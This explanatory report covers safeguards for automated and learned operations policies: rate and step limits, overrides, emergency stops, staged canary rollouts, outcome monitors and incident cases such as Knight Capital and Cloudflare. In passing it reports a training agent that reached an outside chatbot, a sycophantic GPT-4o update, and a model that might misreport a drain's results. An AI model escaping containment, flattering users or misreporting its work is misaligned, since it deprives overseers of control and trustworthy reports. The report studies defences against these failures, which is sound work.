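If each site's limit is a percentage, the combined limit stays at the same share of the whole however many sites there are, because 1% of each of ten sites is still 1% of the whole. Percentages also prevent one site from using the entire allowance, which a single company-wide number would permit.

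Rate limits and concurrency limits fail in different situations, so a fleet needs both. Suppose a reboot takes 20 minutes and a concurrency limit allows 50 at a time, or 150 an hour when all goes well. If a faulty update prevents servers from starting again, each one keeps its slot and the reboots stop after 50. A rate limit of 100 an hour, on its own, would keep approving reboots. The concurrency limit stops them only if the limiter holds each slot until the server passes a health check. If it frees the slot when the reboot command returns, servers that never come back no longer count toward the limit. For a deletion that takes one second, 50 at a time comes to 180,000 an hour, so only the rate limit helps.

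A mechanism for stopping automated actions can be very simple. For example, the programs Google once used to repair new clusters stopped after a fix had failed several times, and notified the user.

#### Overrides

SRSly handles the urgent patch through overrides, which let an authorised person force an approval or a refusal, switch off a constraint, or change its numbers. Perot and Schulman give the examples of rolling out a new kernel faster to close a security hole and preventing extra disruption during a demonstration. An override can apply to particular entities, particular intents or both. It expires automatically and has a maximum duration.

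For the fleet, an override might allow 1,000 reboots an hour for the next 12 hours, for this patch only. The patch then takes about 10 hours, and the damage bound for those reboots rises from 80 to 620. That trade-off may be sensible for half a day but would be bad as a permanent setting, and people forget to undo temporary changes. FINRA found that some brokers' procedures did not ensure that temporarily adjusted limits returned to their earlier values, or did not require anyone to approve and justify the change. The model must not be able to grant itself an override, for the same reason that it must not be able to edit the validator's rules.

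#### When the limiter's own settings are wrong

A central limiter can itself cause a large failure. If a typo changes a limit from 1% to 100%, every program loses its protection at once, and if a constraint wrongly matches every machine, all repairs stop. Google therefore runs regression tests on the rules that map requests to constraints, and SRSly has internal sanity checks. Google also divides the service into separate parts and introduces new settings slowly, so that a mistake affects only some requests at first. For emergencies, there is a "Big Red Button" (the slides' term).

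The slides also sketch a certificate that SRSly issues, presumably so that the system carrying out an action can reject any request without one. Otherwise, a program could skip the check by not querying SRSly.

Google has since written similar requirements for language-model agents. In *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call for rate limits specific to agents and for automatic circuit breakers that end runaway loops. At a lower level, the tools that change live systems enforce global rate limits on every caller, human or agent. No tool should be able to take down production on its own, whoever uses it. The risk of an action also depends on conditions. Taking a cluster out of the load balancer may be harmless at night but dangerous during a regional peak, so a limit that stays the same all day will be too loose during the peak or too tight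 at night.

### When half the machines look broken

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, tightens a rate limit as more machines appear to fail. When a machine (a node) stops responding, a controller evicts its programs so that they can start elsewhere. The long-standing default limit is one node every ten seconds in each zone. If 55% or more of a zone's nodes look unhealthy, the limit drops to one node every 100 seconds, or to zero in clusters of 50 nodes or fewer. Evictions also stop if every node in every zone looks unhealthy.

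The controller evicts nodes more slowly when most of them go silent together, because a broken network between them and the controller is more likely than hundreds of separate breakdowns. Evicting 550 nodes takes about an hour and a half at the normal rate and 15 hours at the reduced one, which gives engineers time to find the broken network. If the nodes really have failed, their programs are down for longer.

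The same idea applies to a learned policy. A sudden jump in proposed actions, like the one a firmware fix caused in Narya, is a reason to slow down and investigate.

Those Kubernetes defaults do not restrict a model that drains nodes itself. Kubernetes checks such drains against a disruption budget, in which an application's owner can set a minimum number of running copies. The budget is a concurrency limit, and deleting the copies directly bypasses it, so the model's account should not have permission to delete them.

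### Limits on the size of a step

A count of actions is of little use where an action sets a number. One ten-degree change to a cooling setting can do more harm than twenty changes of a tenth of a degree. A step limit caps the size of each change. If the controller may change a setting by at most $\delta$ once every $\tau$ minutes, then within $t$ minutes the setting can move by at most

$$\delta\,(1 + t/\tau).$$

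If the temperature can change by only 0.5 °C every five minutes, and detecting and stopping a fault takes the same 36 minutes, a faulty controller could make eight changes and warm the supply air from 20 to 24 °C. Engineers can check in advance whether the servers tolerate that. The weight limit in the HAProxy study was too loose to give such protection, because it allowed changes of 50 points every 10 seconds, enough for a server's weight to fall from 100 to 1 in two steps.

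Percentage limits are risky here because repeated cuts compound. A controller that may remove 10% of a service's current capacity at each step can leave $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the original capacity after eight steps. Measuring each cut against the capacity at the start of the day would leave even less, 20%, after eight cuts of 10%. The steps have to be smaller, or the limiter must also enforce a minimum capacity.

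The limit can also differ by direction. Adding cooling or capacity costs money, while removing either can cause an outage, so the limit can allow large increases but only small decreases. Large increases matter most for the trusted fallback controller. If it has to bring in full cooling half a degree at a time, the step limit will cause the overheating it was meant to prevent.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

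Automated trading without an effective cap cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, though no machine learning was involved. Knight's trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed American shares. The market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

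Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, unused since 2003, had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and never retested the feature. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old feature's flag, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the flag switched on the old feature, which sent orders continuously because the counter no longer stopped it. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

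None of Knight's limits could stop the router. The checks on incoming orders all ran before the router, and the 212 incoming orders were legitimate. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that blocked orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within roughly one second.

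Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had also received 97 automated emails naming the old feature before the market opened that morning, but they did not generally read messages of that type.

A limiter therefore belongs after the last component that can multiply actions. If the fleet's model proposes one reboot and a faulty actuator retries it a thousand times, a limiter that counts proposals records only one action. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a check the SEC names, would have caught Knight's fault directly.

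SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to apply limits before a trade. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that appear to be mistakes or that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, which apply to the total for each customer and for the whole firm. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

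FINRA also criticises brokers for setting thresholds that are unreasonable for their business and for failing to document why they chose them. The fleet's limiter would do badly in such a review. The model makes about 1,000 proposals a month, or 1.4 an hour, so a limit of 100 an hour is about 70 times its normal use. A limit of 5 an hour with the same burst would lower the bound from 80 servers to 23 and hardly ever delay routine work, but the urgent patch and the bad batch of disks would then need overrides.

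### How long stopping takes

After an alarm goes off, someone has to see it and decide to act, and then the software has to stop. The last step can be very quick. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports 35 seconds between the instruction to stop and the end of a research model's output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system that carries out the stop also halts the models' output if the system itself fails. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the stop takes effect where the models run, so it doesn't depend on whether each researcher's program includes a stop function. The remaining delay comes from cached permission checks, and OpenAI is working to remove it.

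The decision can take far longer. On 20 September 2026, according to the same report, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. Under the fleet's limit of 100 drains an hour, a delay of 15 minutes plus two and a half hours would allow 295 drains. A stop 35 seconds after the alarm would limit the number to about 45.

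OpenAI now halts a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. With automatic stops, each false alarm interrupts work. An hour's pause would delay only one or two of the fleet's reboots, though, so the limiter could pause the model at every alarm and leave a person to decide whether to resume.

Even a very fast emergency stop cannot replace a rate limit. At 50 actions a second, a model can drain 1,750 servers in the 35 seconds before a stop takes effect. The stop must also halt actions that are already approved. If 40 drains are queued between the limiter and the actuator, all 40 will still run after the model is switched off. The emergency control that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe therefore blocks new actions and pauses those in progress. It can also withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval.

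### Where the bound fails

The formula multiplies the number of actions by the harm each can do, $h$, so the bound it gives is of little use when $h$ is enormous. For example, a limit of one action per day would have allowed the PocketOS deletion.

It also assumes that the harms simply add up. Eighty drained servers are less than 1% of the fleet, but if those 80 happen to run the login service, no customer can log in. Separate limits for each service, like SRSly's limits for each group of machines, deal with that case. Harm that spreads is worse. Suppose the model installs a faulty setting, and each affected server passes it on to one other server every 10 minutes. With $T = D + S$ and a growth rate $g$, the expected number of affected servers is about

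$$b\,e^{gT} + \frac{r}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right).$$

Doubling every 10 minutes means $g$ is about 4.16 per hour. After 0.6 hours the fleet has about 510 affected servers instead of 80, and the number keeps growing after the model stops.

Late alarms are probably the most common problem. Levy and colleagues needed 10 to 30 days to tell whether a repair had helped. In 10 days, a limit of 100 an hour permits 24,020 actions, more than two for every server in the fleet. Keeping the bound at 80 with that delay would require a limit of six a day. A policy that is wrong every time will usually set off an alarm sooner, but one that is wrong 2% of the time may not, and about 480 of its 24,020 actions would be harmful. Google's load balancers present the same problem because they kept working after the script had marked them for decommissioning. A limit of 1% an hour would have helped only if somebody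 had looked at the list within the next four days.

### Budgets weighted by severity

One way to address these failures is to require more tokens for more dangerous actions. Let one token represent the harm of taking one ordinary server out of service. Draining a server that holds one of the last two copies of a database might require 15 tokens, and deleting a database 10,000. If no action does more harm than its tokens represent, the total harm is at most $b + r(D+S)$ tokens' worth, whatever the mix of actions. Because the bucket never holds more than 20 tokens, the model can never delete a database by itself, and that request has to go to a person.

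Rule 15c3-5 applies the same principle by setting thresholds in capital instead of numbers of orders. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no limit on the size of a single order would have stopped them.

The number of tokens an action requires can also rise as damage accumulates. If the first drain in a service takes 1 token, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, a full bucket is enough for four drains. The fifth takes 16 tokens, so it has to wait about seven minutes for the bucket to refill. The sixth would take 32, more than the bucket holds, so it cannot run until some of the drained servers are back in service.

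These limits depend on how many tokens each action uses. A trusted component has to set that number from facts about the target, not from the model's own description. If a server looks ordinary but holds the only copy of the billing records, the limiter will count an action that destroys them as 1 token.

Requiring more tokens per action does little about late alarms, but changing the refill rule helps. Instead of refilling by the clock, the limiter can return each token only after measurements show that the action did no harm. Tokens used by harmful actions are then not returned, so a bucket of 80 allows at most 80 such actions, however late the alarm comes, unless a measurement wrongly clears one. This rule also slows the system down. If each action needs 10 to 30 days of observation, 80 tokens allow only about three to eight actions a day, and the fleet's model proposes about 33. Operators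 would have to return tokens on quicker evidence, such as a day of normal running, and accept that the limit does not cover harm that takes longer to appear.

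## How does gradual rollout limit a bad model or policy?

Gradual rollout stops a bad update from reaching every site on the same day, which a rate limit doesn't do because it only caps how many actions a policy can take. When engineers retrain the fleet's model, they give the new version control of a few servers and keep the old version on the rest. They expand the new version to more servers only while its results stay acceptable. A faulty version that controls 100 of the 10,000 servers can drain at most 100, however fast it acts.

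Engineers also release ordinary software gradually, but they can read the changes to a program line by line. A retrained model comes with no readable list of changes, as Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a study of robots' learned skills. Engineers mostly have to run the model to find out what changed.

### From replay to full control

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical order for releasing a learned controller. Teams first test it on recorded data and in simulators. The controller then proposes actions that nobody carries out, next controls a small part of the system, and finally takes full control. Teams can also add a stage in which operators approve its proposals.

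In a replay, engineers feed the new policy last year's readings and compare its proposals with what happened. This harms nothing and can include rare events, such as a power failure. But the log holds outcomes only for the actions that the old policy took, which is why Narya's designers let it choose some remedies at random. If the old policy left alone a random 5% of the servers with a certain fault, each of those can stand for 20. In general, the estimated harm per decision under a new policy $\pi$ is

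$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\,h_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the recorded situation, $a_i$ the action the old policy took, $p_i$ the probability with which it chose that action, and $h_i$ the harm that followed. The log must therefore include $p_i$, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that one production system records for every action. The estimate is noisy when $p_i$ is small, because it rests on a few heavily weighted cases.

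A strict gate at this stage also rejects some good updates. In simulated robot tasks, Qin and colleagues' gate rejected all 12 deliberately damaged versions and 22.5% of the undamaged ones.

In shadow mode, the new policy receives live readings and proposes actions, but the system carries out only the old policy's actions. Engineers can discover that a sensor field is missing, that the model responds too slowly, or that it would have drained 2,001 servers in a minute. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, the company used shadow tests for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning in 2025. Uber also ran its guardrail for customer-facing agents in shadow mode, and Pal and colleagues used the traffic to find legitimate requests missing from their list of permitted purposes.

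Shadow mode can't show what the proposed actions would have done, and a disagreement between the old and new policies doesn't show which was right. When an agent works in several steps, the old policy's action determines what happens after each step, so the new agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The new agent's tools must also be read-only or simulated so that it can't make real changes, such as deleting a file.

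Asking operators to approve or correct each proposal adds a judgement about whether it was right. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that went through this stage. Operators accepted 92% of its proposals to transfer a chat but only 51% of its proposed messages. Acceptance rates can understate accuracy, because 37% of the rejections came from operators' preferences or concerned optional steps. Operators who approve by habit, like those in the studies of permission prompts, make a policy look better than it is.

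Borovkov and colleagues used the operators' answers to train a second model that estimates whether a proposed action is correct. The agent now acts alone when that estimate is above a threshold and otherwise hands over to an operator. It completes 45% of sessions without help. In a controlled comparison with about 15,000 customers per group, operators' time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in outcome quality. If results get worse for one kind of request, the system goes back to making recommendations for that kind only.

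A canary is a small part of the system that receives the new policy first, while the rest keeps the old one and serves as a control group. It is the first stage in which the new policy's actions have consequences. Wider stages add more sites, hardware and kinds of work. After full rollout, operators can compare the new policy's results only with past results, unless they keep the old policy running somewhere as a control group.

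Evidence from one stage doesn't automatically carry over to a policy with more authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, argues that promotion should depend on the authority an agent has actually exercised, not on how capable its model is. It also proposes returning an agent to shadow mode when the monitoring data it relies on changes. A policy that keeps learning during the canary raises a similar problem, because the version at the end differs from the one at the start. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes treating each changed version as a new candidate, unless a separate method justifies the learning.

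### How much a quiet canary proves

Suppose a canary carries out $n$ actions and none does harm. If the true harm rate is $p$ and the actions are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 harmless actions, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The old policy usually does some harm too, so engineers need to know whether the new one does more. Let $p_1$ be the old harm rate and $p_2$ the higher rate they want to detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power), each group needs about

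$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

actions. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, that is about 23,500 in each group. A canary that handles 1,000 actions a day needs over three weeks.

The server fleet's model makes only about 1,000 proposals a month, so a 10% canary would take almost 20 years to complete such a test. The same canary could detect a rise in harmful actions from 2% to 10% in five or six weeks. To detect a smaller rise, the fleet's engineers need to measure an outcome that occurs more often than outright harm, such as job restarts after a drain.

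Engineers usually look at a test's results before it ends. If they check ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Uber's system for releasing app features therefore uses a sequential test, which stays valid however often they check. For a metric that averages about 0.8, the test needs at least 18,000 users in the two groups combined to rule out a 3% change with 90% confidence.

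False alarms are a large practical problem. At Meta, every code and configuration change that enters production has to pass an automated health check. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* that some checks covered so few machines that they failed at random. Each false alarm paused or reversed a release, and engineers who received many of them stopped investigating. Owners can now switch a check off for the smallest canaries and test a new one on 30 days of past data. In a year, these and other improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues don't report how many bad changes passed the checks, so the drop could partly come from looser checks.

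### Small canaries and total exposure

Suppose a system carries out 20,000 actions a day, and a new policy doubles the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. If half the system runs the new policy, it takes 2.4 days to carry out the 23,500 actions the test needs, and about 24 more of them are harmful than under the old policy. With a 5% canary, engineers can use the other 95% as the control group, which lowers the number of canary actions they need to about 16,100. Those take 16 days and include about 16 extra harmful actions. The smaller canary therefore prevents seven or eight harmful actions but makes the test last nearly two weeks longer.

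Small canaries are much more valuable when a failure is severe or slow to appear, because the damage then depends on how long the alarm takes. If every action is harmful and the alarm comes after 30 minutes, a rollout to half the system will have carried out about 208 harmful actions, compared with about 21 for a 5% canary. If the harm takes ten days to appear, the numbers are 100,000 and 10,000.

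It therefore makes sense to start very small, in order to catch gross failures cheaply, and then widen. If the system carries out $N$ actions a day, and stage $i$ gives the new policy a share $s_i$ of them for $t_i$ days, the total exposure is $N\sum_i s_i t_i$ actions. Here is a one-week schedule for the same system:

| Stage | Actions by the new policy | Running total | Harm rate still possible if no harm has occurred |
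|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for one day | 200 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 5% for two days | 2,000 | 2,200 | 0.14% |
| 25% for two days | 10,000 | 12,200 | 0.025% |
| 50% for two days | 20,000 | 32,200 | 0.009% |

Each expansion of the rollout risks harm that the evidence so far has not revealed. A policy that does harm in 1.5% of its actions has a 5% chance of getting through the first day unnoticed, and it would then take about 30 harmful actions in the next stage if nobody stopped it. Under this schedule, the chance of detecting a doubling of the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% reaches 80% only in the last stage, when the new policy already controls half the system. Holding the 5% stage for 16 days would be more cautious, but it would delay every useful update by two weeks.

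### Why a healthy canary can mislead

These calculations assume that the canary resembles the rest of the system. If 2% of the fleet's servers have an old disk controller that the new policy handles badly, a random canary of 50 servers has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Engineers can avoid this by including some servers of every hardware type, but they can't include conditions that haven't occurred yet. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of an outage in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. A change of that kind two weeks later triggered the outage.

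Other effects appear only at scale. Suppose a new policy keeps a quarter of its servers out of service. In a canary of 100 servers, it removes 25, and the rest of the fleet easily absorbs their work. Across 10,000 servers, it removes 2,500, leaving fewer than the 8,000 the company needs. Running the policy in shadow mode and counting its proposals across the whole fleet could reveal this problem, even though no single drain would look wrong.

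The canary and the control group can also affect each other. When the new policy drains a canary server, the server's jobs move to control servers and slow them down. The control group then looks worse than it should, which hides some of the harm. Assigning each site to a single policy reduces the problem if jobs stay within their site. A switchback experiment instead alternates the whole system between policies, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling plants on alternate days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists switchback experiments, along with shadow tests, among the parts of running a learned policy in production. But one policy's effects can carry over into the other's turn. For example, a server drained on Monday may still be empty on Tuesday.

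A canary can also measure the wrong thing. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily. The trial before release had looked good because the few users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some harm takes time to appear. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an update to the network software on Microsoft's Azure servers that caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation. The installation script had missed one hardware revision, which left old firmware working with a new driver.

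### Which of several rollouts is to blame?

Li and colleagues' system, Gandalf, traced those crashes to the right update while many others were in progress. At the time, Azure began more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several in one day. When rollouts overlap like this, an increase in crashes in a canary may come from another update rather than the new policy.

Gandalf first groups error messages into types of fault and looks for types that have become unusually common. Each such fault counts as a vote against every update that the machine had recently received, and as a veto in favour of any update that it received only afterwards. For each update, Gandalf calculates

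$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the number of faults within 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole period since the update, and $B$ is the number in the 72 hours before the update. The weights $w_i$ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a period counts only if $P_i$ exceeds $B$.

Suppose 50 machines develop a fault less than an hour after receiving update X and 30 hours after receiving update Y, and the same fault had occurred four times in the three days before each update. The 50 faults count against X in all four periods, with a total weight of 15, but against Y only in the two longest, with a total weight of 3, so X scores five times as high.

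Timing alone would still link many updates to faults they did not cause. Gandalf therefore discards an update unless at least 80% of all machines with the fault had it while the update was going out. It attributes the fault to the highest-scoring update that remains, and lowers the scores of old updates over time so that a new bug with a familiar error message is linked to recent ones. A classifier trained on past cases then decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the rollout. A quick analysis takes about 5 minutes, and a fuller one, which covers 30 days of data, takes about 3 hours.

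During 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software that runs on the machines hosting customers' work. Li and colleagues report a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 100% for this software, but the recall figure means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller problems. For the services that manage the cloud, they report a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%. In over 1,200 regional rollouts of these services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real problems. By the usual definition, its recall was 37 out of 39, or about 95%. The 99.8% seems to be the share of its approvals that were correct.

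Gandalf can attribute a failure to the wrong update. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder without causing any immediate error. A later update to another component failed because it needed that folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. In another case, a team dismissed Gandalf's correct warning as irrelevant and continued the rollout, then found the bug in its own code when the same warning came back at the next stage. In tests of a newer diagnostic tool, *Praxium* (2026) found that several installations in quick succession made it harder to tell which of them had caused a fault. Operators can make attribution easier by not starting a new policy's canary on the day of a firmware update.

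### The file that reached Cloudflare's whole network

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses. Software regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Websites that relied on Cloudflare began showing error pages at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but engineers didn't stop distributing the file until 14:24,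 and most traffic didn't recover until 14:30.

The database change was gradual, which made the diagnosis harder. The query only sometimes ran on an updated part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Staging the database change did not protect users, because the next step sent each new file to the whole network at once. Staging has to cover the last step before a change affects users, for the same reason that Knight Capital needed its limits after the router.

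Cloudflare already released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that configuration changes, including this file, skipped this process and reached the network in seconds. If each new file had gone to 1% of machines for a few minutes first, the crashes would have shown up there. With three stages of five minutes each, the last machines would have received every file 15 minutes later than the first. That delay matters for a model that tracks changing attacks, but it does far less harm than three hours of errors.

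A canary that checked only for errors would still have missed part of the problem, because machines with an older version of Cloudflare's software didn't crash. They gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. To catch this, the canary also has to compare the model's scores with those of the control group. Uber tracks the distribution of its models' predictions after release.

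By May 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and reverses bad changes automatically. A machine that can't read a new file now keeps the last good one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without the bot check. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates go to non-paying customers first. The company estimates that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

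The new safeguards were also changes to a live network, and one of them caused another outage at Cloudflare in February 2026, before the safety programme was complete (Cloudflare, 2026). It was an automated task for removing customers' address ranges, which engineers had written to replace a risky manual procedure.

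## How can measured outcomes reveal and stop harmful behaviour?

A policy that passed every stage of a gradual rollout can start to do harm months later, as workloads change and sensors break. Operators therefore have to measure outcomes for as long as the policy is in control. They also need software that reacts to the measurements, because nobody watches a dashboard closely for months.

SOL is a 2022 framework by Wang and colleagues for small learning agents on Azure servers. Each agent retrains continuously on the server it manages, so engineers can't test every new version before it takes control. The framework therefore builds protection into the running agent.

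### Two loops in one agent

SmartOverclock, one of three agents that Wang and colleagues built with SOL, sets processor speeds. Running a processor above its normal speed helps some programs but only wastes power on others. Every second, the agent chooses 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz for a customer's virtual machine. It can't look inside the machine, so it learns from the number of instructions the processor completes per second. It chooses a speed at random 10% of the time and otherwise uses the one it has learned is best.

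SOL splits the agent into two independent loops. The model loop collects readings, updates the policy and puts predictions in a queue. The actuator loop takes predictions from the queue and sets the speed. Learning needs much more computing time than setting a speed, and customers' work has priority, so the model may stall for seconds at a time. If a single loop did both jobs, a stall would leave the last speed in place until the model recovered.

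The first safeguard, data validation, discards impossible readings. A processor can't complete a negative number of instructions, or more instructions per second than its top clock speed multiplied by the most it can complete per cycle.

Model assessment tests the quality of the model's predictions. The agent compares the reward it received while overclocking with the reward it would expect at normal speed, and averages the difference over the last ten seconds. If the average falls too low, SOL stops sending the model's predictions to the actuator and sends a default prediction of normal speed instead. The model keeps learning in the background, so SOL can resume using its predictions once they improve.

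Every prediction, including the defaults, has an expiry time. If the actuator receives no fresh prediction within five seconds, it returns to normal speed by itself.

The outcome check ignores the model. It uses three processor counters to calculate

$$u = \frac{\text{active cycles} - \text{stalled cycles}}{\text{total cycles}}.$$

If $u$ is low, the processor is mostly idle or waiting for something else, such as a disk, and a higher speed would achieve little. If the 90th percentile of $u$ over the last 100 seconds is below a threshold, the check restores normal speed and halts the actuator loop until activity increases.

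Every agent must have a clean-up function that stops the agent and returns the server to a clean state. An engineer can run it without knowing how the agent works, even if the agent has hung or crashed, and running it twice does no extra harm.

### Breaking the agents on purpose

Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards by causing failures in SmartOverclock and two other agents, SmartHarvest and SmartMemory. SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work and must return them before the customer needs them. SmartMemory moves less-used data to slower, cheaper memory.

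| Agent and failure | Without the safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings are impossible | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock: model always picks the top speed, for a program limited by its disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock: model stalls for 30 seconds as work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| SmartHarvest: model learns from misleading usage data | Slowest responses take up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |
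| SmartHarvest: model stalls for one second as demand rises | Slowest responses take up to 30% longer | Effect up to three times smaller |
| SmartMemory: workload keeps changing | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

The largest difference, 268% against 18%, came from model assessment, not the outcome check. Part of the remaining 18% probably comes from the random choices, which continue even when SOL withholds the model's predictions. In a separate test, the outcome check switched off overclocking during long idle periods.

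All the tests ran on a single server and involved the kinds of failures that the safeguards target. The tests show that each safeguard works as intended, but not how many failures in a real cloud would get past all of them.

### Why an outcome check is late

The SmartMemory test shows that an outcome check alone can be slow to correct the effects of an inaccurate model. The workload alternated between 150 seconds of activity and 80 seconds of sleep, which made it hard to learn. The target was for at most 20% of memory accesses to go to the slow memory. When accesses briefly exceeded that limit, the outcome check fixed the problem immediately by moving the most-used data back. But about 800 seconds into the test, the model became inaccurate for a long stretch, and the outcome check alone took several minutes to restore the target. With model assessment also switched on, SOL stopped using the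 bad predictions and avoided the violation.

An outcome check can't react until harm has happened, been measured, and become large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. A bad prediction is often visible sooner. Yu and colleagues describe a monitor that estimates how long the system has before it becomes unsafe and issues a warning if the time is too short. Outcome checks can catch failures that nobody predicted, because they don't depend on knowing what leads to harm, as such early warnings do.

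Measured outcomes can reveal harmful behaviour only if the measurements don't depend on the model. SmartMemory's model decides how often to scan each region of memory. If it scans a busy region too rarely, it records few accesses, so the region looks quiet and the low scan rate looks correct. Wang and colleagues therefore scan a random 10% of regions at the highest rate, whatever the model recommends, and the outcome check uses hardware counters instead of scans.

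A language model that manages a server fleet could mistakenly report that a drain went smoothly when it had lost three jobs. The outcome metric should therefore come from the scheduler's record of which jobs restarted, and the model should not have write access to that record.

### A test that allows constant checking

Wang and colleagues mostly chose their thresholds by experiment, which doesn't show how often a healthy policy would set off an alarm. Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely, as it does in a canary release, and a production monitor may run a check after every action for a year.

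A betting test solves this problem. Suppose the fleet's operators will accept a harm rate of at most 1% and want to know quickly if it has risen to 5%. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each action by how much more likely the result would be at 5% than at 1%:

$$\text{harm: } \frac{0.05}{0.01} = 5, \qquad \text{no harm: } \frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.96.$$

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.9596 = 1$, so the score doesn't grow on average. At lower harm rates, it shrinks on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the score ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With an alarm at 20, a healthy policy therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a false alarm, however often anyone checks the score.

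Here is the score if every twentieth action does harm:

| Actions | Harms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 3 | 12 |
| 80 | 4 | 27 |
| 100 | 5 | 62 |

Five harms in 100 actions, in any order, give a final score of about 62, but the alarm sounds as soon as the score passes 20, in this example at action 80. If the first two actions both do harm, the score reaches 25 and the alarm sounds then. At a true harm rate of 5%, the alarm takes between 73 and 112 actions on average, or four to six harms. The fleet's model makes about 33 proposals a day, so the alarm takes two to three and a half days, plus the time needed to measure the last outcome.

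If the true rate is 2%, twice what the operators accept, the score from a bet on 5% tends to shrink, and the alarm may never sound. A bet on 2% would detect that rate, but it would need at least 765 actions on average. Operators can run both bets and average the two scores, which still keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

A long healthy period also makes the test slow to react. After 1,000 harmless actions the score is about $10^{-18}$, and if every later action were harmful, the policy would cause 28 harms before the alarm instead of 2. Restarting the score each week prevents this, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5%, the alarm threshold would have to rise from 20 to 1,040. At a harm rate of 5%, the test would then need at least 168 actions on average to raise the alarm, which is fewer than the 230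 taken in a week.

The guarantee also assumes that the chance of harm stays at or below 1% for each action, whatever has happened before. If one power cut ruins ten drains, the score jumps even though the policy did not cause the failures. Operators could count harms with a common cause as a single harm.

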